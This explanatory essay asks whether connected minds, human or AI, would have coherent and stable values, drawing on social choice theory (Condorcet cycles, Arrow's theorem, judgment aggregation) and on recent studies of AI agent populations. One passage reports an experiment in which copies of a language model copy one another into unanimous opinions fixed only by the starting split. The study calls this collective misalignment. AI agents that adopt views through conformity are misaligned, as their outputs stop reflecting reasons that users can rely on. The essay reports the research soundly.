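# Whether a collective of connected minds would have stable, coherent values

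## What would it mean for connected minds to have values of their own?

A collective is a set of minds, human or artificial, that influence one another and produce joint judgments or choices. Juries, parliaments and companies are familiar examples, and populations of AI agents that read and answer one another are a recent one. Several human brains wired together would also be a collective. People talk about such groups as if they wanted things, saying that a company wants growth or that an electorate prefers lower taxes. But members with sensible values may produce joint judgments that contradict one another, or may talk one another into a view that none of them had good reason to adopt. So even when each member's values are coherent and stable, it is an open question whether the collective's would be.

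Three lines of research bear on that question. Economists and philosophers have proved theorems about rules that combine many people's preferences or judgments into one. Psychologists, sociologists and physicists have studied how opinions spread through groups and how groups come to agree. The oldest line, on when a crowd judges better than its members, goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 1780s. Most of this work concerns people, but researchers now run similar experiments on groups of language models, the text-generating AI systems behind chatbots.

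### How closely minds can be linked

Coupling is how strongly and how often members' states affect one another. A committee is loosely coupled, because its members meet only occasionally and leave with most of their opinions unchanged. A social network keeps its users in contact all day, but only through words and pictures, which they can ignore.

Thousands of AI agents (programs built on language models that act with little supervision) can read one another's output. They do so publicly on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that works like Reddit and opened in January 2026. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) counted about 185,000 agents that had written 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments there by early October. The number of agents active each week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen by more than 90%. The agents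 are also less separate than their number suggests, since the security firm Wiz traced the site's 1.5 million registered accounts to about 17,000 human operators.

The most tightly connected minds are brains joined by an interface. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainNet, a 2019 system that linked three people playing a Tetris-like game. It read two players' decisions from their brain signals and sent them by magnetic stimulation to the brain of the third, who could not see the screen. Danaher and Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, imagine minds becoming more closely joined until the members dissolve into one. They treat merging as a matter of degree, with couples and companies already merged to some extent.

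These steps rank the channels between minds, but a better channel does not guarantee more influence. Each BrainNet sender transmitted only whether to rotate a block, which is less than a committee member conveys in a sentence. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) checked whether agents' later posts on Moltbook moved toward their own earlier posts with the most votes and away from those with the fewest. The movement looked the same when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post also did not make the commenter's later writing more similar to that post. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence".

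*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 Moltbook agents for a month and found more signs of influence. Agents posted more after one of their posts won many votes, and they converged on the norms of the communities they wrote in. The two studies differ partly because they measured different things, since an agent can post more often without changing what it writes about. But they do seem to disagree about how heavy participation affects an agent. Li and colleagues found that the busiest agents drifted least, while *MoltNet* reports that agents matched their declared personas less closely the more they interacted. In either case, the number of messages is a poor measure of coupling, which can be judged only by whether members change.

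### Coherent values and stable values

Coherent values are preferences and value judgments that do not contradict one another and can guide choice without cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Stable values last over time, survive changes of membership and small disturbances, and change only for reasons the collective would accept. A group can easily have one without the other.

Suppose a village council has money for one project. One majority of councillors prefers a park to a clinic, another prefers the clinic to a school, and yet another prefers the school to the park. This loop, called a majority cycle, can form even when each councillor's own ranking is consistent. If no councillor changes their mind, the three votes come out the same every year. The council's values are then stable but incoherent, because whatever it builds, a majority would have preferred something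 else.

The next village lets the chair of its council rank the projects, and chooses the chair by lot every January. On any given day, the ranking is complete and free of cycles. But it may reverse when the chair changes, and the only reason anyone on the council could give is that the lot fell to a different person.

Stability in this sense requires more than persistence. A group may cling to a view for years only because each member sees the others clinging to it, even though none of them could give a reason for it. It is also no failure for a group to drop a value after hearing a good argument against it.

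### Three things a "collective value" can be

Saying that a group values something can mean several things, and how much coherence one should expect depends on which is meant. *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, by the philosopher Christian List, distinguishes several of these meanings, and *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (Pettigrew 2022) extends List's scheme. Most of their examples concern beliefs, but the distinctions also apply to preferences and values.

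Often a collective value is just a summary of what the members value. To get one, somebody has to apply an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns members' preferences or judgments into one collective preference or judgment. Different rules, such as majorities, averages and medians, can give different answers for the same people. It can also be unclear how many members must hold a view before it counts as the collective's. Pettigrew considers the claim that Russia in 1916 believed Rasputin was evil, and doubts that it would be true if 62,820,011 Russians thought him evil and 62,820,010 thought him good.

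A summary of a group may also fail to describe any of its members. Li and colleagues found that after the opening burst on Moltbook, the average content of a day's posts changed little from day to day, while individual posts remained very different from one another. An outside observer could report a steady collective focus even if no agent shared it.

A collective value can instead be the output of a decision procedure. Pettigrew imagines a hiring committee whose three members each rank four candidates. From best to worst, one member ranks them Agnes, Bethany, Caleb, Dragan; another ranks them Agnes, Dragan, Caleb, Bethany; and the third ranks them Bethany, Dragan, Caleb, Agnes.

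After talking it over, the committee agrees to present Caleb as the best candidate because nobody ranked Caleb last, though nobody ranked Caleb first either. If the rules had required the committee to add up the rankings and choose the lowest total, Agnes would have won with 6 and Caleb would have finished last with 9. The committee's preference for Caleb has a real effect, since it can get Caleb the job, but no member holds that preference. Similarly, a jury may properly return a verdict of not guilty even when every juror privately believes the defendant is guilty on the basis of evidence that the judge has ruled out.

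In the most demanding sense, a value belongs to the group itself, as an agent whose own goals guide what it does. In Pettigrew's example, nobody at a university believes that women's labour is worth less than men's, but its pay, promotion and working conditions make best sense on the assumption that the university itself believes this. On List's account, a group is an agent only if its behaviour fits a reasonably systematic pattern of beliefs and desires. It can have local lapses, as individual people often do, but thoroughgoing irrationality would remove the reason for treating it as an agent.

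So the question of coherence has no single answer for all groups. List points out that an inconsistent opinion poll need not be a problem, because the people in the sample never formed a single agent. A committee does have a practical problem if its procedure produces contradictory instructions. A group that contradicts itself badly enough has no values in the sense that an agent has them, although pollsters could still summarise its members' views.

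### What agreement guarantees

A group is in consensus when all its members state the same view, whether or not that view is right or privately held. If the members do privately hold the values they agree on, and each member's values are consistent, then the shared values cannot contradict one another, because they are all part of each member's consistent set. List makes this point about what he calls common attitudes, which every member holds, believes the others hold, believes the others believe everyone holds, and so on.

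Everyone may believe that everyone else accepts a norm when hardly anyone does. List cites survey evidence that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Such people may go along with a practice they privately reject, and their compliance reinforces one another's mistake. List expects this kind of consensus to be more fragile than a sincere one, since it may end once a few people publicly admit their disagreement. That seems right where members can speak openly, though it also explains why repressive governments restrict the places where they might.

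### Pooling facts and pooling values

The best-understood reason for combining many minds applies to judgments of fact. If members judge somewhat better than chance and their errors are not correlated, pooling their judgments tends to cancel the errors. Condorcet's jury theorem and its descendants make this precise. These theorems assume that one alternative is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call their main metaphysical assumption.

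Value judgments may not be true or false in the way factual judgments are. In *Collective Wisdom*, List discusses a historical case, taken from the social theorist Jon Elster, that involves both kinds of judgment. In 1789 the French Constituent Assembly debated whether the country's legislature should have one chamber or two. Put very simply, the deputies had to judge whether a second chamber would stabilise the regime, and whether stabilising it was desirable. Events could in principle show a deputy to be wrong about the effect of a second chamber. But the radicals and moderates who wanted stability and the reactionaries who didn't were hardly making imprecise estimates of the same quantity. List notes that on some accounts a premise about what is desirable has no independent truth value.

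How far this limits the pooling of values depends on one's view of ethics. If moral claims are true or false whatever anyone believes, the jury theorem can apply to them, provided people are better than chance at judging them, which is hard to check. If instead a value judgment is correct just because most people in the group hold it, an honest vote settles the matter by definition, since there is no separate fact that the group could get right or wrong.

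Work on language models faces the same difficulty. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that combines the moral scores of several models into one collective score, with an estimate of each model's reliability, and then adjusts the models that fit worst. The paper states that it measures alignment with a consensus of the models and does not claim a single true moral label. But the method can then rate a model as unreliable simply because it disagrees with the rest. If the models share a bias, the consensus will contain it, and the adjustment will pass it on to a dissenting model that didn't have it.

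List distinguishes the challenge of matching the facts from the challenge of forming judgments that fit together. The second challenge, coherence, applies to values as well as facts, because a group can contradict itself even if there is no moral truth for it to track.

### Two ways of failing

A collective whose members differ can contradict itself even when each member is consistent. This happened when the village council voted on the park, clinic and school. Each councillor's preferences were consistent, but combining them by majority vote produced a contradiction, which raises the question of whether another aggregation rule would do better.

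It can also fail when members agree only because they imitate one another. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, produced a very pure case of this failure. They gave each of 50 copies of one language model, Gemma 3 27B, one of two opposed opinions. They then repeatedly picked a copy at random, told it which opinion every other copy held, and asked which one it supported. The copies kept no memory of earlier rounds.

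When the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved toward the first, so the model leans that way. When 35 of the 50 agents started with the second opinion, some groups returned to the first and others moved toward the second. When 45 did, nearly every group united behind the second. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, which here means that the group departs from where it goes when it starts evenly split, regardless of which opinion is right.

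The effect did not appear in every test. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", the same model returned to renewable energy from every starting point, and a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such trap on the gender question. The agents also saw only each other's positions and exchanged no arguments, so the experiment isolates copying and cannot show what a group that gave reasons would do. But the groups that ended up against the model's leaning were unanimous or close to it, and they had no contradiction left to remove on this question. They stayed there only because of the starting split that the experimenters had chosen.

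The usual way to prevent cycles in the council's preferences is to bring its members' views closer together through discussion or shared information. But this increases coupling, which also lets members copy one another. If Li and colleagues are right about Moltbook, it avoids unfounded agreement only because its agents barely affect one another, and they have reached no consensus despite all their talking.

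## Can many rankings be combined into one consistent ranking?

The village council's preferences among the park, clinic and school formed a cycle because of how its members' rankings combined. Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, using three equal factions that rank three options.

| Faction | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Factions 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. B beats C by the same margin, with support from factions 1 and 2, and C beats A with support from factions 2 and 3. Requiring a larger majority does not always prevent such a loop. With ten options and ten factions whose rankings are rotated in the same way, nine tenths of the members support each step.

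If the council votes on two options and then sets the winner against the third, the option that enters last wins, so the order of the votes determines which project is chosen. If A faces B first, A wins and then loses to C, but if B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) explains that this cycle is one instance of a wider problem of inconsistent majority judgments.

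### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is hard to fault when there are only two options. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, cite Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority voting is the only rule that always gives a result, counts all votes equally, favours neither option and lets one changed vote break a tie. For three or more options, the economist Kenneth Arrow took a new approach in 1951. He listed what any acceptable rule should do and asked which rules do it, rather than testing rules one at a time.

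In the usual notation, x Rᵢ y means member i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means i strictly prefers x to y. R and P without the subscript stand for the collective's ranking. A profile lists one ranking for each member. The table follows the modern statement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result whatever consistent rankings the members hold. | R exists for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of complete, transitive rankings |
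| Social ordering | The result is a complete ranking without cycles, perhaps with ties. | x R y or y R x; if x R y and y R z, then x R z |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ* order x and y alike for every i, then R and R* order x and y alike |
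| Non-dictatorship | No single member's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no i such that x Pᵢ y implies x P y for all x, y and every profile |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group ranks three or more options. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering. The first condition is demanding because the rule must handle every possible combination of members' rankings, and three members ranking three options can produce 2,197 combinations if ties are allowed.

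### Why the conditions conflict

The standard proof uses decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if the collective prefers one option to another whenever all the coalition's members do. By weak Pareto, the coalition of everyone is decisive. The proof then shrinks this coalition to one person.

The proof begins by showing that a coalition with power over one pair of options has power over the others. Suppose a coalition's preference for A over B prevails even when everyone else prefers B. Suppose also that its members rank A over B over C, and that everyone else ranks B above both A and C. The collective prefers A to B because the coalition does, and B to C because everybody does. By transitivity, it must prefer A to C. But the outsiders could have ranked A and C either way, and by the independence condition, the collective's ranking of A and C depends only on how individuals rank those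 two. So the coalition is decisive for A over C. Similar arguments extend its power to every pair.

Suppose we split a decisive coalition into two parts. One part ranks the options ABC, the other ranks them BCA, and everyone outside the coalition ranks them CAB. These are Condorcet's factions, except that their sizes may differ. The whole coalition prefers B to C, so the collective does too. If the collective also prefers B to A, the BCA part has prevailed against everyone else, so it is decisive. If not, the collective ranks A at least as high as B, and therefore above C. Only the ABC part prefers A to C, so in that case the ABC part is decisive. Either way, a smaller coalition is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive member, a dictator.

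### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow showed that no rule for combining rankings meets his conditions for every possible set of individual rankings. A council whose members mostly agree may still have a consistent majority ranking. Even without one, the council could act by drawing lots. But no rule can guarantee, before the members' preferences are known, that the group's choices will follow a single ranking reached in the way Arrow required.

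"Dictator" is also a weaker notion than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines Zelig, a committee member who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits closest. On a committee of three that votes by majority, someone always shares Zelig's preferences, so his strict preferences always prevail. This makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, even though he only copies others. The committee's ranking also never contains a cycle, because two identical ballots decide every comparison. Copying can therefore make the ranking coherent, but the ranking then depends on where Zelig happens to sit.

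### Who sets the agenda

Many choices are matters of degree, such as how much to spend on parks and how much on clinics. Political scientists represent such options as points in a space with one dimension for each issue. Each voter has an ideal point and, in the simplest version, prefers whichever option is closer to it.

McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that, with two or more dimensions, majority cycles can generally be expected to run through the whole space. A chain of majority votes leads from almost any point to almost any other. The exception is a space with an unbeatable point, which exists only if the voters' ideal points balance around it almost perfectly.

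Such a chain can even end at an option that everybody likes less than the starting point. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, give an example with three voters and four policies. From best to worst, one voter ranks them z, w, x, y; another x, y, z, w; and the third y, z, w, x. Two of the three voters prefer y to z, two prefer x to y, and two prefer w to x, yet all three prefer z to w. If the group starts at z, a chair who wants w can get it by proposing y, x and w in that order, with a majority approving each step.

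If the chair has to announce the whole sequence in advance, voters who think ahead can limit the chair to x in this example. But Ali and colleagues show that thinking ahead doesn't protect them when the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the last vote. Suppose there are three rounds and the chair ranks the policies w, x, y, z. If the voters accept y in the first round, the remaining two rounds will take them to w. If they reject it, those rounds will take them from z to y and then to x. Two of the three voters prefer w to x, so they vote for y knowing that it leads to w.

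More generally, Ali and colleagues prove that with enough rounds the chair always gets their favourite policy if every other policy has an alternative that both the chair and a majority prefer to it. This condition is almost certain to hold in the standard spatial model with three or more dimensions. The result depends on a deadline, because in models where talks can go on forever, the possibility of reopening any decision limits the chair's power.

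Whoever sets the agenda can sometimes choose what the collective appears to value. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain why this power is usually smaller than McKelvey's theorem suggests. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences, voters must back proposals they only barely prefer, and the sequence of votes may be impractically long. The paper relates the length of the sequence to the size of the "yolk", the smallest circle that touches every line dividing the voters' ideal points in half. When the yolk is small, a few votes can bring policy toward the centre, but moving it far outward takes many votes that swing policy wildly back and forth. If the status quo must enter the voting last, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires, only a proposal that a majority prefers to the status quo can replace it.

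### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

The problem disappears if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on a line so that each member has a favourite and likes the others less the farther they lie from it on either side. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, three bears choose a temperature for their porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm, with hot as second choice. Mama and Baby outvote Papa to choose warm over hot, and Papa and Baby outvote Mama to choose warm over cold.

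The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that this always works with an odd number of voters. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) explains why. The median voter's favourite beats anything to its left because the median voter and everyone to the right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same reasoning applies to anything to its right. *Notes to Arrow’s Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) points out that Condorcet's factions can't be placed on such a line. Each of their options is some faction's last choice, but the middle of three options on a line can't be anyone's last choice.

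The bears agree only on what they are arguing about. This agreement is much weaker than consensus, and discussion might plausibly produce it. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether it does in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from nine Deliberative Polls. In these events, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, spends a weekend discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and then answers the same questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, from electricity supply in Texas to Australia's head of state. For each issue, List and colleagues found the line that fitted the most participants and recorded the share it fitted.

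That share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention, but did not rise on average on the three that the public had already debated heavily, where it started much higher. The biggest change was on sharing property-tax revenue among the towns around New Haven, where the share rose from 52% to 80%. Although people came to see the issues in more similar terms, agreement about the best option increased on only four of the thirteen.

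Participants' preferences might have lined up just because they adopted the rankings of politicians they liked. Two findings suggest this isn't the full explanation. The average rise was 15 points among participants who finished with more factual knowledge and 5 points among the rest, although better-informed people may differ in other ways. In New Haven, half the participants discussed revenue sharing before the airport and half discussed it after. Each half's rankings on revenue sharing shifted mostly or entirely around the time it discussed that topic.

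Every issue in the polls had a majority winner both before and after discussion, though on eight issues the winner changed, so the polls did not show discussion breaking an actual cycle. Discussion helps by making cycles less likely, but it may disadvantage some members. If a debate about energy settles into a trade-off between cheap and clean, no position between the two reflects the main concern of a participant who cares mostly about jobs.

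### How often cycles occur

If every strict ranking were equally likely, three voters ranking three options would produce a cycle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6% of the time. The probability approaches 8.8% as the number of voters grows, and it also rises with the number of options.

Real voters don't rank options at random. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. After converting the ratings into rankings, Barbaro and Kurella found no parliamentary election, out of 212, in which a cycle left no overall majority winner. They found one such cycle among 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups of voters.

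Earlier reviews had less evidence. *Condorcet's Paradox* (2006) concluded that cycles were not widespread but had clearly occurred in some elections, and Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, still considered the question unsettled. Barbaro and Kurella's data nearly settle it for national elections. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that one or a few lines of political conflict shape most people's views of the parties, which keeps the rankings orderly.

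This evidence is weaker for groups that choose among things other than parties. An election offers a few fixed platforms, whereas McKelvey's theorem covers every point in the space, including those that no party would propose. When three people divide a sum of money by majority vote, cycles are unavoidable, because two of them can always gain by splitting the third's share. A collective that bargains over resources should therefore expect more cycles than one that picks a government.

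### Looking beyond the pair

If a group's preferences can't be arranged along a single line, the group can give up another of Arrow's conditions, usually independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, does this by adding up the members' rankings, the method that would have chosen Agnes for Pettigrew's hiring committee. It never produces a cycle, and for Condorcet's three factions it produces a three-way tie, which is consistent but doesn't help them choose a project.

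The Stanford Encyclopedia shows how the Borda count breaks the independence condition. One voter ranks four candidates ABCD and two others rank them BACD. With four points for first place and one for last, B wins by 11 to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

Whether that is a defect is debatable. The political theorist Gerry Mackie gives the example of the 2000 American presidential election, in which Ralph Nader ran against George W. Bush and Al Gore. Arrow's condition would forbid using voters' opinions of Nader to help decide whether the public preferred Gore to Bush, even though Nader was on the ballot and relevant to the election.

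Members can also give more information than a ranking by grading every option, say from "excellent" to "terrible". The group can then order the options by their median grades. With an odd number of members, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. It requires members to use the words in roughly the same way. If one member's "good" could be another's "poor", a result close to Arrow's impossibility theorem applies again. Comparing how strongly different members care would require still more from them.

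### Leaving some pairs unranked

The group could instead accept an incomplete ranking, placing one option above another only when every member does. This ranking cannot contain a cycle if the members' own rankings don't, but it includes few comparisons. It is empty for Condorcet's factions, and for the three voters in Ali and colleagues' example it only places z above w. New members can remove comparisons from the ranking but never add any.

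A less demanding version of this idea doesn't help much either. The philosopher Allan Gibbard studied rules under which strict preferences must be transitive but ties need not be, so A may tie with B and B with C while A beats C. An unranked pair can be read as such a tie. He proved that if all the other conditions except non-dictatorship are kept, every such rule creates an oligarchy. The collective adopts any strict preference that all the oligarchs share, and never goes against a strict preference of any one of them. Requiring unanimity makes everybody an oligarch, so the collective has no view where members disagree, and whatever is already in place tends to stay.

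### Lying about one's ranking

All this assumes that the rule receives the members' real rankings. In the Borda example, the voter who moved B to the bottom may have done so only to help A win, without changing their opinion of B. Borda is said to have replied indignantly to this objection that he meant his method for honest people.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. In the 1970s Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick a single winner from members' reported rankings. If members may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, either the same member always gets their favourite of those options or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting. Single-peaked preferences avoid this problem too. When the group adopts the median member's favourite, a member whose own favourite lies to the left of it can only leave the result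 unchanged or push it farther right by lying, so lying doesn't help them.

If members could read one another's preferences, the rule could take each ranking directly from the member's mind. Nobody could then submit a false ranking, so Gibbard and Satterthwaite's problem would not arise. Arrow's problem would remain, because his theorem applies to everyone's true rankings, and Condorcet's factions form a cycle even when they are all honest.

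It matters, though, that the rule uses rankings read directly from members' minds. Members who can see one another's rankings but still cast their own votes can more easily work out which false vote would benefit them. Openness also gives an agenda setter the knowledge of everyone's preferences that McKelvey's result requires. Members could use the same knowledge to think ahead, which would restrain a setter who had to announce the agenda in advance, but not necessarily one who could adjust it after each vote.

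## Can a group hold consistent judgments and act as one agent?

Groups often have to combine judgments as well as rankings. A council that closes a factory usually has to give reasons that fit its decision, so it has to combine its members' judgments on several connected questions. Majority voting on these questions can produce a contradiction, even though each has only two possible answers.

Suppose three councillors, Ana, Ben and Cora, are deciding whether to close the village tannery. They all agree that the council should close it if the smoke is making people seriously ill and the villagers' health matters more than the tannery's jobs, and should otherwise leave it open.

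| | The smoke makes people ill | Health matters more than jobs | The council ought to close the tannery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each reason for closing the tannery and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Ana and Ben accept the reason about smoke, and Ana and Cora accept the one about health, so only Ana accepts both.

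The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this pattern in courts with several judges, which can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether the judges vote on each legal issue or directly on the case. The philosopher Philip Pettit later generalised it as the "discursive dilemma". Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, argues that these are different problems. Kornhauser and Sager's paradox needs a legal doctrine that makes some questions the grounds for deciding others.

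A discursive dilemma occurs whenever the majority's judgments contradict one another. List explains that this can happen whenever a group votes on three or more statements that cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed. Condorcet's cycle is an example, with the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A".

### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002 List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group that judges two independent statements, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. In the table, Jᵢ is the set of statements that member i accepts, and F is the rule that turns the members' sets into the group's.

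| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result whatever complete and consistent judgments the members hold. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exists for every list of complete, consistent sets |
| Collective rationality | The group accepts either each statement or its negation, and never contradicts itself. | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) is complete and consistent |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments. | Reordering J₁, …, Jₙ leaves F(J₁, …, Jₙ) unchanged |
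| Systematicity | The group's judgment on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement. | If p ∈ Jᵢ exactly when q ∈ Jᵢ* for every i, then p ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exactly when q ∈ F(J₁*, …, Jₙ*) |

No rule meets all four conditions, as the tannery case shows. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of people who accept a statement can matter. Two councillors accept that the smoke makes people ill, two accept that health matters more than jobs, and two accept that the council ought not to close the tannery. So the council must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, collective rationality requires it to accept their opposites, so it must favour closing the tannery while denying both reasons for doing so.

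The same argument works for larger odd numbers. We can add councillors in pairs, one accepting both premises and one rejecting both, and the three statements still have equal support. With an even number, the council can split evenly over closing the tannery, and the rule must then accept either both "close it" and "don't close it" or neither.

As List reports, Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees showed in 2006 that if we drop anonymity and keep the other conditions, only dictatorships remain. Suppose each of two coalitions can carry a statement by supporting it. If exactly the members of the first accept P and exactly the members of the second accept Q, the group accepts both and must therefore accept "P and Q". Only people in both coalitions accept that, so their support must also be enough. Since the group must always decide one way or the other, these overlaps can shrink until a single person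 is left, much as the decisive coalitions did in Arrow's theorem.

Systematicity is more debatable, and Mongin questions it. Later theorems cover groups that use different standards for different statements, provided that they decide each statement only by the votes on it and accept whatever all their members accept. A dictator is then unavoidable only if chains of inference lead from any of the statements to any other. The tannery questions aren't connected in this way. The council could demand unanimity for every "yes" and count anything less as "no" without ever contradicting itself. But Cora's vote alone would then commit the council to the view that the smoke isn't making people seriously ill.

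### Deciding by premises or by conclusion

The council could vote only on the premises and draw the conclusion from them. The tannery would then close against the wishes of Ben and Cora, but the council could give reasons for its decision. List and Pettit point out that people may disagree about which statements are the premises. A councillor who is sure the tannery should stay open may take that as a reason to doubt one of the arguments against it.

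This method also rewards lying. Cora believes that health matters more than jobs, but she also thinks the tannery should stay open. By voting "no" on whether health matters more, she can defeat that premise and keep the tannery open. Franz Dietrich and List proved that a voting rule can prevent such manipulation only if it decides each statement by the votes on that statement alone. Deciding by premises doesn't meet this condition, because it derives the conclusion from the votes on the premises.

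With more premises, a group can even overrule all its members. List and Pettit imagine employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. If each of three employees rejects a different premise, every premise still passes by two votes to one, and the employees must give up the pay rise even though all three oppose doing so.

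Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, shows that requiring more than two thirds for each premise would prevent this. But some decisions have no such remedy, such as whether a proposal meets at least two of four criteria. Any group that votes on each criterion separately can then overrule a unanimous membership, unless it has a dictator. Nehring argues that overruling everyone is hard to justify when members are deciding about their own interests, but may be acceptable when, like judges, they share responsibility for a decision. The employees clearly have a complaint, while the councillors have a weaker one because they are deciding partly for other people and owe them an explanation.

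If the council voted only on the conclusion, the tannery would stay open by two votes to one. The council would have no view about the smoke or about health and jobs. It couldn't explain its decision, because Ben and Cora have different reasons for it. The decision would also give little guidance if somebody applied to open a second tannery with dirtier smoke.

### Settling questions in sequence

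The council could also take the questions one at a time, accepting the majority's answer unless its earlier decisions imply a different one. List calls this a sequential priority rule. It prevents contradictions, but the earlier answers may determine the last one regardless of how members vote on it.

| Order of questions | Does the smoke make people ill? | Does health matter more than jobs? | Should the council close the tannery? |
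|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, health, closure | Yes | Yes | Yes (inferred) |
| Smoke, closure, health | Yes | No (inferred) | No |
| Health, closure, smoke | No (inferred) | Yes | No |

The order of the questions determines whether the tannery closes and what the council believes and values. If the council asks about health last, it concludes that health doesn't matter more than jobs, although two of its three members think it does. Whoever sets the order can choose among these results.

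Often nobody chooses the order in which a group takes up questions. List and Pettit describe a party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. By then it may have to accept cuts that most of its members oppose or reopen an earlier decision. Two groups with identical members could therefore end up with different values because the questions arose in a different order, even if no member ever copied another. Either group might then keep its values for years.

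List notes that ranking some questions above others can also be a virtue, since people often want constitutional principles to take precedence over ordinary laws. That defence works when members have a reason for putting one question before another, but the party decided on taxes first only because that question came up in January.

### Supermajorities and agreement

A higher threshold can prevent contradictions without an order of priority. If the council accepts a statement only when more than two thirds of its members do, any three statements it accepts share at least one supporter. Since no councillor accepts contradictory judgments, the council can't accept three statements that contradict one another. With three councillors, though, more than two thirds means everyone, and Ana, Ben and Cora aren't unanimous about anything, so the council would have no view on any of the questions.

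A larger council can also fail to accept a conclusion that its own judgments imply. Suppose a council of nine usually accepts a claim only if at least seven councillors do. Seven accept that the smoke makes people ill, and seven accept that health matters more than jobs, so the council accepts both claims. But perhaps only five councillors accept both and so favour closing the tannery. The council then has no view on closure, although its judgments imply that the tannery should close. It could accept whatever its judgments imply, but it would then be closing the tannery on five votes instead of the usual seven.

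The council might instead adopt the consistent set of judgments that has the fewest total disagreements with its members. In the tannery case, this produces a tie between Ana's, Ben's and Cora's views, just as the Borda count produced a tie for Condorcet's factions.

Majority voting gives consistent judgments without any of these adjustments if the members' views are similar enough in structure. List and Pettit describe a case in which an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, on every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The person in the middle then belongs to every majority, so the majority's judgments are as consistent as that person's. Ana, Ben and Cora can't form such a line because each of them is alone on one question and would have to stand at one of its two ends.

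### When a group counts as an agent

To be an agent, a group needs consistency, among other things. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit define an agent as a system with beliefs about its surroundings, desires about how they should be, and the capacity to act on those desires in light of those beliefs. According to Kang's 2015 master's thesis, *Can Groups Be Agents?*, List and Pettit attach standards of rationality to this definition: an agent's beliefs must fit the facts, its actions must fit its beliefs and desires, and its attitudes must fit together.

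In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) adds that an agent must be able to pursue its goals in varied circumstances. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child are acting together, but nothing about them as a group settles what they would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. A company or a church has procedures for new situations, and these usually settle what it would do.

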